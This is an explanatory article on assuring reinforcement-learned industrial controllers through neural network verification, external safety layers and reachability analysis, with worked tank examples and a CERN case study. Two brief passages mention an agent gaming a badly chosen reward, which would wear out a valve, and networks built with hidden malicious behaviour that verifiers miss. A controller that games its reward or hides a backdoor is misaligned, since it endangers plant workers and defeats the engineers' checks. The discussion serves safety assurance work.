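# Assuring the safety of learned industrial controllers: evidence from the weights and rules kept outside

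## Learned controllers in industrial plants and two ways to assure them

Industrial plants depend on automatic controllers, which read measurements such as level, temperature and pressure and adjust valves, fans and heaters. Engineers usually design these controllers by hand. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to do the job using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. The trained networks often beat conventional controllers in simulation, but they are rarely used in production where a mistake could injure someone or wreck equipment. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the lack of a principled test for whether a trained controller is safe to deploy. The pattern is similar in buildings, where mistakes are less dangerous than in a chemical plant. *From PID to Reinforcement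 Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies had reached a real building.

A company that wants to switch on a learned controller can seek assurance that it is safe in two ways. Because the network is a fixed calculation once training ends, engineers can inspect it and try to prove mathematically how it will behave. Or they can leave the network unexamined and write separate rules that limit what it can do to the plant. Judging either option requires some knowledge of control loops, how training works, and the protection plants already have.

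### The control loop, and a tank as an example

NIST, the US standards agency, describes the basic control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target, the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command. The cycle repeats at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. The plant is the physical process with its sensors and actuators, and the policy is the function that turns measurements into commands. Policy and plant form a closed loop because each command changes the next measurement.

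Most low-level industrial control loops use a PID controller, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead using a plant model, a set of equations that predict the plant's next state. Engineers write limits on temperature or level directly into the planning problem. A neural network can replace either kind of controller.

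Consider a tank whose rim stands 2.0 m above its floor. Any level above 2.0 m is an overflow, so the unsafe set, the collection of states that must never occur, is every level greater than 2.0. Once a minute the controller sets the inflow, and the level changes by the rule

h' = h + u − 0.2

where h is the level now, h' the level a minute later, u the inflow during that minute and 0.2 the outflow, both in metres of level. This equation is the plant model. The controller has no direct access to h. It receives y, the reading of the level sensor, which equals h only while the sensor is accurate.

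The policy is a neural network with two units:

u = ReLU(0.4 − 0.4 ReLU(y − 1))

ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(0.3) is 0.3 and ReLU(−0.3) is 0. The inner unit computes how far the reading exceeds 1 m. The outer unit starts from an inflow of 0.4, subtracts 0.4 for every metre of that excess, and never goes below zero. The constants in the formula are the network's weights, which training would normally find.

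| Reading y (m) | Inner unit | Inflow u | Change in level if the sensor is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Below 1 m the inflow stays at 0.4. The level settles at 1.5 m, where inflow and outflow balance. Starting at 1.0 m, it climbs to 1.2, 1.32 and 1.39 m in the first three minutes; starting at 2.0 m, it falls to 1.8, 1.68 and 1.61 m. Anyone can check the behaviour of a network this small by hand. Practical networks have thousands of weights or more, and nobody chose them individually.

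### How reinforcement learning finds the weights

Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program runs the policy for a period called an episode, records each state, action and reward, and then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. It repeats this many times. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a very simple version of this method. The reward grows by one for every time step in which two state variables both stay within 0.2 of zero. When either variable leaves that band, the reward returns to zero and the run restarts. After each episode, the program changes the weights slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward.

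Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, put the general aim in terms of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. Training looks for the policy π that minimises

J(π) = E[φ(x₀, u₀, x₁) + φ(x₁, u₁, x₂) + …]

where x is the plant's state at each step, u the action, φ the cost of one step (a deviation from the set point, say, or the energy used) and E the average over random disturbances and starting states. Everything that training optimises passes through that average.

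Tens of thousands of trials on a working plant would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Engineers therefore usually train the controller in a simulator or from logs of past operation, and the resulting policy is only as good as the match between the simulator and the real process. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one, both in simulation and on the real system. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller was cheaper (7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour) and kept closer to the required supply, with a deviation of 0.9 kelvin against 1.1. On the real system, its deviation was 3.5 kelvin, while the rule-based controller's stayed at 1.1, and the cost advantage disappeared, even though the developers had calibrated their simulator. The real trial lasted only three days,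 so the exact figures are not very reliable, but a deviation more than three times as large is hard to put down to chance alone.

Transfer sometimes succeeds. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* also describes an agent that engineers trained on a model calibrated with measured data and then ran in a building for a two-month cooling season. The agent improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

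### Why a high reward is no guarantee of safety

Even if the simulator were perfect, the score could still hide an overflow. Suppose the tank's cost each minute is the distance between the level and 1.5 m. Controller A holds the level at 1.51 m all day, for a total cost of 14.4 over 1,440 minutes. Controller B holds exactly 1.5 m except for one lapse, when it leaves the inflow at 0.4 for three minutes and then shuts it for three. The level goes through 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7 m before returning to 1.5 m, so B's cost for the day is 1.8. By the measure that training optimises, B is eight times better than A, even though it overflows the tank every day.

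A penalty for each minute above the rim can make A the better policy, but it has to exceed 12.6. If B lapses on only one day in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 1,438, because a rare event has little effect on the average. Engineers seldom know in advance how rare the failure will be. Bloor and colleagues point out that, in general, good penalty coefficients are hard to find, and even they don't guarantee that a controller will always stay within the limit.

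A more principled version, constrained reinforcement learning, keeps the safety cost separate and requires its expected total to stay below a threshold. If the threshold for the tank is 0.01 overflow minutes a day, the version of B that lapses once in a hundred days meets it, yet still overflows three or four times a year. Bloor and colleagues call this statistical safety and contrast it with hard safety, in which the plant respects the limit at every time step. They write that process plants typically need hard safety, both during and after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a machine-learning perspective, on the grounds that a violation may be rare and catastrophic, and a smooth numerical penalty may be unable to represent it.

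*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly chosen reward. This problem matters for any scheme built on limits. For example, a tank controller rewarded only for water throughput might keep the level under the rim but slam the valve open and shut until it wears out. Evidence that a plant stays out of its unsafe set is therefore weak evidence that it runs well, and vice versa.

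### The layers of protection in a plant

A learned policy is usually added to a plant that already has several layers of control. Sensors and actuators form the lowest layer. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged industrial computers, form the next layer and run the individual control loops. A supervisory level coordinates these controllers and sends them set points. Within one site this is typically a distributed control system; for pipelines, power grids and other scattered equipment it is a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Human operators watch the process on screens, respond to alarms and can change set points. Engineers can place the learned policy at different levels. It might command a valve directly, or it might only choose set points that conventional controllers then follow, which gives it less direct influence over the equipment.

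A hazardous process also has a safety instrumented system, separate from the ordinary control system. It has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as shut-off valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST notes that designers often make it independent so that a failure in the ordinary control system does not impair it, although some modern designs let the two communicate. On the tank, it could be a separate float switch wired to a second inlet valve. The switch would work the same way whether a PID controller, a neural network or a person had set the inflow.

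Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level (SIL). IEC (2022), an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four levels by how much they reduce risk. A SIL 1 function makes an accident more than 10 and up to 100 times less frequent, and each further level raises both limits tenfold, up to 100,000 at the top of SIL 4. In IEC's example, a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years does so about every 800 years once a function with a reduction factor of 80 is in place. The level applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve, so a neural network alone cannot have one. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario before it does harm, unaffected by the event that began it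 or by the other layers. The layer must also meet conditions on reliability, integrity, auditing, access security and the management of changes.

A protection layer must be independent of whatever starts the accident, so a learned policy cannot count as a layer against an accident that its own error starts, however good its record. A safety rule that reads the same level sensor as the policy has a similar weakness, because a fault in that sensor can affect both.

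HSE's *Control systems*, older guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives figures for how much credit the other layers deserve. An operator who has to respond to a hazard typically fails one time in ten, or one time in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training. For a control system that is not safety-related, a company can claim a failure rate no better than one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If it claims a better rate, the system becomes safety-related and needs all the evidence that this requires. The owner of a learned policy can therefore use it in the control layer and claim modest credit, or claim more and take on a much heavier burden of proof.

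Even a policy given modest credit affects how often the layers above it must act, so its quality still matters when there is a separate safety system. Suppose the float switch fails on one demand in a hundred. If the policy drives the level up to the switch once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years. If it does so every year, the tank overflows about once in a hundred years. For this reason, HSE asks designers to take account of ordinary control failures.

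### Two routes to assurance

The first way to assure a learned controller is to examine the trained network. Because its weights are fixed, an analyst can try to prove a statement about every input in a given range, or to work out what parts of the network compute. The second way is to treat the network as a black box and limit what any network in its place could do. Logic outside the network might replace an action it classifies as unsafe, raise an alarm when the plant departs from the conditions the designers assumed, or shut the process down. This kind of safety argument can still hold after retraining because it does not depend on particular weights, although a worse network will trigger the outside logic more often.

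The weights alone cannot show that the controller is safe, because the formula for u does not include the height of the tank's rim. If the same network is installed on a tank with a rim at 1.4 m, the tank will overflow, since the network still drives the level toward 1.5 m. A proof about the network therefore needs a specification, a precise statement of what must not happen, and someone has to supply it from outside. The external rule needs the same specification. In the first route, engineers apply it to the network before it runs, and in the second, they apply it to the network's actions while it runs.

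Writing that rule takes more work than the tank example suggests. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego et al., 2025) separates functional requirements, such as a temperature that should settle around 30°C, from safety requirements, such as a temperature that must never pass 60°C. In the process it describes, a safety engineer states the hazard, a control engineer turns it into limits on plant variables, and a formal methods specialist translates those limits into logic or equations that a verification tool accepts. The three use different vocabularies and commonly misunderstand each other, and the cycle often needs several rounds.

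Fink and colleagues also distinguish properties of a single step from properties of the loop. "At any reading of 2.0 m or more, the inflow is zero" is a property of the network alone, and the table above already suggests that it holds. "The level never exceeds 2.0 m" is a property of the network, the plant model and the sensor together, over every future minute. The plant's owner cares only about the second property, which can be false even when the first is true, for instance if the sensor reads low.

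Neither route protects against errors in the specification. IEC cites a Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving conventional control systems, which traced 44% of them primarily to the specification and 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and the study did not concern neural networks, but it suggests that even a flawless proof or filter would not have prevented the largest group of those incidents.

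The routes also fail in different ways. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) explains that a controller may still be safe when a proof fails, because the methods work with sets of possible states that are larger than the real ones. An outside rule can fail by acting too late. The same paper gives the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already travelling too fast to avoid it. The tank is easier to protect because shutting the inlet always lowers the level within a minute, so a rule that looks one minute ahead is enough as long as the valve, the sensor and the outflow behave as the model assumes.

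## Proving what the network outputs

Most of the claims that engineers try to prove about a trained network have the same form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y

For the tank, X could be all readings between 1.8 and 2.0 m, and Y all inflows up to 0.1 m a minute. The statement then means that the controller adds at most 0.1 m a minute when the tank reads nearly full. A verifier is a program that tries either to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y, or to show that there is none. Ordinary testing can also find counterexamples, but even a thousand good results leave the readings between the tested ones unchecked.

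Someone still has to choose X and Y. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its networks take five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and pick one of five advisories. The system's designers required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Rules like this suit plant controllers because they cover a whole region of operation.

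Much of the research concerns a weaker property, robustness, which requires only that small changes to a given input have little effect on the output. A robustness proof for the tank at a reading of 1.9 m would hold even if the inflow there were dangerously high. Fink and colleagues point out that most tools cover only small neighbourhoods around an input because the general problem is hard to solve in practice.

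### Solving for a counterexample

An engineer can hand the whole network to a general-purpose solver as a set of equations. For the tank controller these are

z = y − 1
v = ReLU(z)
w = 0.4 − 0.4v
u = ReLU(w)

To prove that the inflow stays at or below 0.1, the engineer adds the range of readings, 1.8 ≤ y ≤ 2.0, and the opposite of the claim, u > 0.1. Any values that satisfy every line are a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the claim is true.

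Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs, and each ReLU becomes linear once the solver fixes whether its input is positive, so the solver can check the cases one by one. The inner unit can't be off, because that would require a reading of 1 m or less, which is outside the range. With the inner unit on, w equals 0.8 − 0.4y. If the outer unit is off, the inflow is zero. If it is on, the inflow exceeds 0.1 only at readings below 1.75 m, which are also outside the range. No case allows an inflow above 0.1, so the claim holds.

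SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") automate this kind of search and use each dead end to rule out further combinations. Mixed-integer solvers do it with a switch d that is either 0 or 1. For a unit whose input z lies between a negative number a and a positive number b, the engineer writes

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ b·d, v ≤ z − a(1 − d)

Setting d to 1 forces v = z, and setting it to 0 forces v = 0, so the four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. Both kinds of solver give the right answer given enough time, but the number of cases can double with every unit. There can be more than four billion cases with 32 units, and about 10⁹⁰ with the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network.

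Katz and colleagues showed that a solver can often avoid most of these cases. Their program, described in *Reluplex* (2017), handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) summarises it, the program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent and correcting them as it goes. It splits a unit into its two cases only when these corrections don't resolve the inconsistency.

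### Bounding the output

A faster approach gives up exactness and computes a range that certainly contains every possible output. The simplest version, interval propagation, pushes a range through the network one operation at a time. For tank readings between 1.8 and 2.0 m:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| y | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| z = y − 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| v = ReLU(z) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| w = 0.4 − 0.4v | 0 | 0.08 |
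| u = ReLU(w) | 0 | 0.08 |

The inflow lies between 0 and 0.08, which proves that it is at most 0.1. The calculation needs no case analysis, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

Intervals work less well when a claim involves several quantities that depend on each other. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the reading and the inflow never add up to more than 2.2 for any reading from 0.5 to 2.0 m. (The tank's rim height plus a minute's outflow is 2.2, so if the sensor is accurate, the claim rules out an overflow in the next minute.) Interval propagation gives a reading of up to 2.0 and an inflow of up to 0.4, so a sum of up to 2.4, and the proof fails. But these two maximums never occur together, because the inflow is 0.4 only when the reading is 1 m or less.

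Modern verifiers avoid much of this error by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the input. They replace each ReLU with a pair of straight lines, one below it and one above it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a unit whose input z lies between a < 0 and b > 0:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

Here α is any number from 0 to 1. If a unit's input can't change sign within the range, its output is exactly zero or exactly z, and the lines introduce no error. The verifier starts from the quantity being bounded and works backwards through the layers. At each ReLU it substitutes one of the two lines, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. This gives a linear bound, which it can evaluate at the corners of the input range. Li and colleagues compare the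 running time to that of an ordinary gradient calculation.

On the tank, the outer unit is never off for readings up to 2.0 m, so u = 0.4 − 0.4v. The inner unit's input runs from −0.5 to 1.0. Because v has a negative coefficient, an upper bound on u needs the lower line, v ≥ α(y − 1), and this gives

y + u ≤ 0.4 + 0.4α + (1 − 0.4α)y

With α = 0, the bound at 2.0 m is 2.4, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, it is 2.0, which proves the claim and is also the exact maximum. The choice of slope can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds. In a large network, the verifier adjusts thousands of slopes by gradient ascent to find the tightest bound, a technique called alpha-CROWN.

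### Splitting the range

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier divides the problem into smaller ones, a procedure called branch and bound. Plain intervals failed to prove the 2.2 limit on the tank, but they succeed once the verifier splits the range of readings:

| Range of readings (m) | Highest inflow | Bound on the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | split |
| 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.4 | 1.65 | proved |
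| 1.25 to 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | split |
| 1.25 to 1.625 | 0.3 | 1.925 | proved |
| 1.625 to 2.0 | 0.15 | 2.15 | proved |

The three pieces together cover the original range, so the claim holds everywhere in it. With several inputs, the verifier must also choose which one to split. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the input with the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

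The verifier can also split on a unit instead of an input, treating "this ReLU is on" and "this ReLU is off" as separate problems. Beta-CROWN builds those conditions into the linear bounds, and alpha-beta-CROWN, the leading verifier, combines it with the tuned slopes. Splitting on inputs suits controllers, which often have only a few. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so halving the range of one barely changes the problem.

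Alpha-beta-CROWN first looks for a counterexample. It takes many candidate inputs and moves each in the direction that brings it closest to violating the claim, while keeping it within the allowed range. If it finds none, it computes bounds once for the whole range before splitting the problem. It stops with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, the answer "unknown".

The annual competition for these tools gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for a deliberately simple entry that searches for counterexamples and computes tuned linear bounds but never splits. It settled 92 of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, while alpha-beta-CROWN settled all of them. Most of the difference was in proofs, of which the simple tool completed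 54 and alpha-beta-CROWN 139.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that this holds even for simple networks. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Here the solution is a counterexample, and running the network once confirms it. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast general method for verifying networks would give fast methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which decades of research have found none.

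One of the competition's benchmarks turns a logic problem into a network. Its designer generates a random formula from true-or-false variables and builds a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs make the formula true, and the second stays at or below zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Both can happen together exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such formula.

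Unless P equals NP, every exact verifier will be slow on some networks. This is a worst-case result, and a network trained to run a valve may be much easier to verify. For the ACAS Xu networks, the original proofs in 2017 took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement.

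How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Another benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, by making more of its units switch on and off within the range being checked. Two controllers that behave identically can therefore take very different amounts of time to verify. This gives engineers a reason to consider verification during training rather than only afterwards.

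### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools. Thirteen took part in the 2026 competition. Alpha-beta-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows the best result by any tool on six of the benchmarks.

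| Network | Weights | Inputs | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Power-grid dispatch | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Database and video-streaming components | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
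| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove what the network outputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN answered every question about components with up to 37 million weights but failed on a fifth of the questions about image classifiers a tenth that size, even though each of those questions covers only tiny changes to a single picture. It answered 38 of the 60 questions in a set whose designer chose them partly for their difficulty.

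Controllers with a handful of inputs are among the easier cases, and nine of the tools settled every question about the taxiing aircraft. The benchmark closest to industrial practice uses networks that predict how to dispatch generators on a power grid. The verifier checks how badly the predictions can violate limits on power balance, line loading, generator output and voltage when demand varies around a known case. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 62 of the benchmark's 69 claims and refuted six. A learned controller for a single process unit will usually be smaller than these networks, so size alone is unlikely to prevent a proof about its outputs.

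The tools contain errors. Although the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples that are hard to find. Nnenum, an older tool, gave 58. False proofs are more serious than false alarms, because a false proof could put an unsafe controller into service, while a false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time.

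A proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network, so Cordeiro and colleagues recommend that verifiers write out their reasoning for a small, separate program to check. Some tools can already do this, and the competition's organisers want to require it eventually. It would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition and gave no wrong answers.

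### CERN's cooling tower controller

Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have tried several of these methods on a controller meant for the cooling towers that help supply the Large Hadron Collider with chilled water. The towers remove heat by spraying warm water through a stream of air. The controller chooses between three modes. In ventilation mode a fan drives the air, in showering mode the air moves by natural draught, and in bypass mode the water skips the spray. The controller also sets the fan speed, and it has to keep the outlet temperature within strict limits while using as little energy as possible.

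Model predictive control does this well but needs more memory and computing power than a PLC offers. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) examines a preliminary neural network that imitates the predictive controller. The network has four hidden layers of eight units each and takes three temperatures as inputs. It was trained on the predictive controller's decisions rather than by reinforcement learning, but the methods apply equally to both because they use only the finished weights.

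The team wrote down six properties and tried to check them with three tools. PLCverif, which CERN develops, translates the PLC program itself into a form that a model checker can search. Z3 is a general SMT solver. Nnenum verifies ReLU networks by propagating sets of values through the layers. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool could not check the property.

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample |
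|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some input leads to each of the three modes | 4,932 ± 5,908 | 454 ± 88 | under 1 | yes |
| Some input leads to each of four fan-speed ranges | 6,162 ± 5,909 | 1,741 ± 1,588 | under 1 | yes |
| In ventilation mode the fan runs at 60 to 100% | 2,469 | 1,049 | – | yes |
| Ventilation mode stays on if all temperatures rise | 144 | 727 | under 1 | yes |
| The mode scores never become negative | 11 | – | – | no |
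| A slight change of input leaves the mode unchanged | 3,517 | 2,820 | – | yes |

The first two rows give the mean and standard deviation over several runs. A counterexample in these rows is a good result, because the team asked the tools to prove that a mode or speed was impossible, and a counterexample is an input that produces it. The last row is ambiguous, since any controller that switches between modes must switch somewhere, and the counterexamples show the engineers where. But the network broke the fan-speed limit and the rising-temperature rule, so the draft controller did not behave as its designers intended.

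The team replayed counterexamples in Siemens' PLC simulator to make sure that they were not artefacts of a tool, and the one for the fan-speed limit was real. A replay on the controller's own code also quickly exposes mistakes in the assertion being checked. The assertion printed in the paper for the fan-speed limit lacks the "not" that the other five contain, and taken literally it would fail on normal inputs, though this may be only a misprint.

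The gaps in the table come from limits on what each tool could express. Nnenum accepted only networks with one output, so the team had to split the controller into one network for the mode and another for the fan speed. Nnenum could then no longer check a rule that linked the two. It also could not check the test for slight changes, which compares the modes in two consecutive PLC cycles. The team fixed the starting temperatures in the fourth property, so it became a claim about one region of inputs, although it also looks like a comparison between two inputs.

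The fifth property concerns the softmax function, which uses exponentials to convert the network's raw scores for the three modes into positive shares. The exponential of any real number is positive, so the property always holds mathematically, but it can fail on a PLC if a number grows too large for its format and overflows. Only PLCverif could check for overflow, because it worked on the program with its actual data types, and it found none.

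The team also tested every possible input. The three temperatures had one decimal place and limited ranges, with 51, 41 and 131 possible values, which makes 273,921 combinations. A Python script checked all of them against all the properties in 288 seconds, while PLCverif's separate runs took more than twelve hours in total. If the real controller also receives temperatures in steps of a tenth of a degree and within those ranges, the exhaustive test is as conclusive as a proof, and it lists every violation instead of just one. But it doesn't scale, because a fourth input with 100 possible values would raise the time to eight hours, and a fifth like it to more than a month.

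Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023), in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, stress that CERN had not deployed the network. The laboratory's advice has changed since the study. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommended using PLCverif as much as possible and turning to a specialised verifier only when PLCverif became too slow. In their 2025 review, Fink and colleagues conclude from the literature and their own experience that model checking is unsuitable for deep networks or those with many inputs. They still value it for finding bugs introduced when engineers translate a design into PLC code. They favour tools that combine bounds, exact solving and the search for counterexamples, and say these can handle networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs.

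The restrictions that limited the 2023 study have since eased. In 2026 the competition adopted VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification language that can express claims about several networks or several runs of the same network, so a rule that compares two temperatures no longer needs a fixed starting point. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which the CERN team could not get to work in 2023, now accepts softmax and rules that combine several outputs. The cooling tower network, with 32 units and three inputs, is also much smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, which the best tools verify routinely.

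### From the verified model to the running controller

A verifier rarely analyses the program that runs in the plant. Most tools read the network from a file in a standard format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion to this format as largely manual and unverified, so a mistake in it can produce a correct proof about the wrong network. At CERN, the weights went from the PLC code to an intermediate format and then to ONNX, with the softmax left out because nnenum could not handle it.

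A proof about the network also depends on the code around it. A controller usually rescales its measurements before the network receives them, so a proof about readings from 1.8 to 2.0 m can't be relied on if the scaling is wrong. Engineers also often encode an on/off input, such as a pump's state, as 0 or 1, while the verifier checks every number in between. It may then report a counterexample with the pump at 0.97, which can never occur.

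Number formats are harder to deal with. Many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the order of additions, which the ONNX format doesn't fix. Cordeiro and colleagues cite research that found inputs for which a formally proved property failed when the network ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Other researchers built networks with hidden malicious behaviour that verifiers can't detect if they ignore rounding. A PLC that runs one fixed program in sequence should at least avoid the variation that parallel processors introduce. Small controllers sometimes store weights as 8-bit integers, which removes some of the rounding problems but changes the function the network computes. The mainstream verifiers don't cover such networks directly.

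The competition had the same problem. Its earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so a proof and a counterexample for the same claim could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns a proof only if it violates the claim with no tolerance when the organisers run it on a fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not resolve them.

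Engineers can get some protection against rounding errors by leaving a margin. The tank proof gives a highest inflow of 0.08, and the limit is 0.1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors of a two-unit network amount to less than a millionth, so the conclusion also holds for the running program. If the limit had been exactly 0.08, rounding could have pushed the inflow over it. Errors can accumulate in deeper networks, so the engineer needs either a larger margin or a tool that accounts for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

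Counterexamples are easier to transfer to the plant than proofs. A single run on the PLC or its simulator shows whether a violation is real, but repeated runs cannot confirm that a proof still holds after conversion. The company also has to repeat the verification whenever it retrains the controller, even slightly.

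## Proving that the controlled plant stays safe

A network can pass every check on its outputs and still drive a plant into its unsafe set. Suppose the network and the accurate sensor are the same as before, but the tank's inlet pipe is so long that each change in inflow arrives four minutes late. After several minutes at full inflow, the level is rising through 1 m.

| Minute | Level (m) | Inflow commanded | Inflow arriving |
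|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 2.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The network still satisfies the rule from the previous section, since it never commands more than 0.1 at readings between 1.8 and 2.0 m. The tank overflows because the network first commands a cut in inflow at 1.2 m, but the cut takes effect only once the level has reached 2.0 m. The weights don't describe the pipe, so proving safety over time also requires a plant model.

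The proof then concerns the closed loop as a single function, which Li and colleagues write as

g(x) = f(x, π(x))

where x is the plant's state, π the policy and f the plant model. For the original tank, without the long pipe, this works out as

g(h) = h + 0.2 for levels up to 1 m
g(h) = 0.6h + 0.6 for levels from 1 to 2 m

The state has to contain everything that affects the next step. With the long pipe, it includes the level and the four amounts of water still in the pipe, so the same tank has five state variables instead of one.

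The specification also has to refer to time. The simplest kind requires the plant to avoid the unsafe set at every step. Signal temporal logic, one of the languages that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, review, can also express deadlines. For example,

□(h > 1.9 ⇒ ◇[0,2] h < 1.8)

means that whenever the level exceeds 1.9 m, it must fall below 1.8 m within two minutes. The original tank meets this requirement, because a level of 2.0 m falls to 1.8 m after one minute and 1.68 m after two.

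### Following a set of states through the loop

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the plant could be in one step later. It repeats this for each later step and checks whether any of these sets overlaps the unsafe set. If none does, no run from the starting set can reach an unsafe state.

For the tank, take all levels from 1 to 2 m. Bound propagation gives an inflow between 0 and 0.4. If the verifier treats level and inflow as independent, the next level lies between 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8 m and 2 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 m, which includes an overflow. This is the same kind of false alarm that interval propagation gave for the network alone, and splitting the range, here at 1.5 m, removes it again:

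| Level now (m) | Inflow | Level a minute later (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 1.3 to 2.0 |

Every level in the last column lies between 0 and 2 m, so this range is an invariant set, which the level can never leave once inside. A calculation covering only one minute therefore proves that the tank never overflows, provided that the plant model and the sensor are right.

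Larger systems rarely give an invariant set so quickly. The analysis then continues until the newest set lies inside the previous one, which proves safety for all future time, or until it reaches a time limit. If it stops at the time limit, the proof covers only that period, so following the tank for 50 one-minute steps guarantees safety for 50 minutes.

Errors also build up from step to step. Without the split, the computed range of tank levels grows by 0.2 m at each end every minute and runs from 0 to 3 m after five minutes. By then, the control loop would have brought all the real levels to between 1.46 and 1.54 m.

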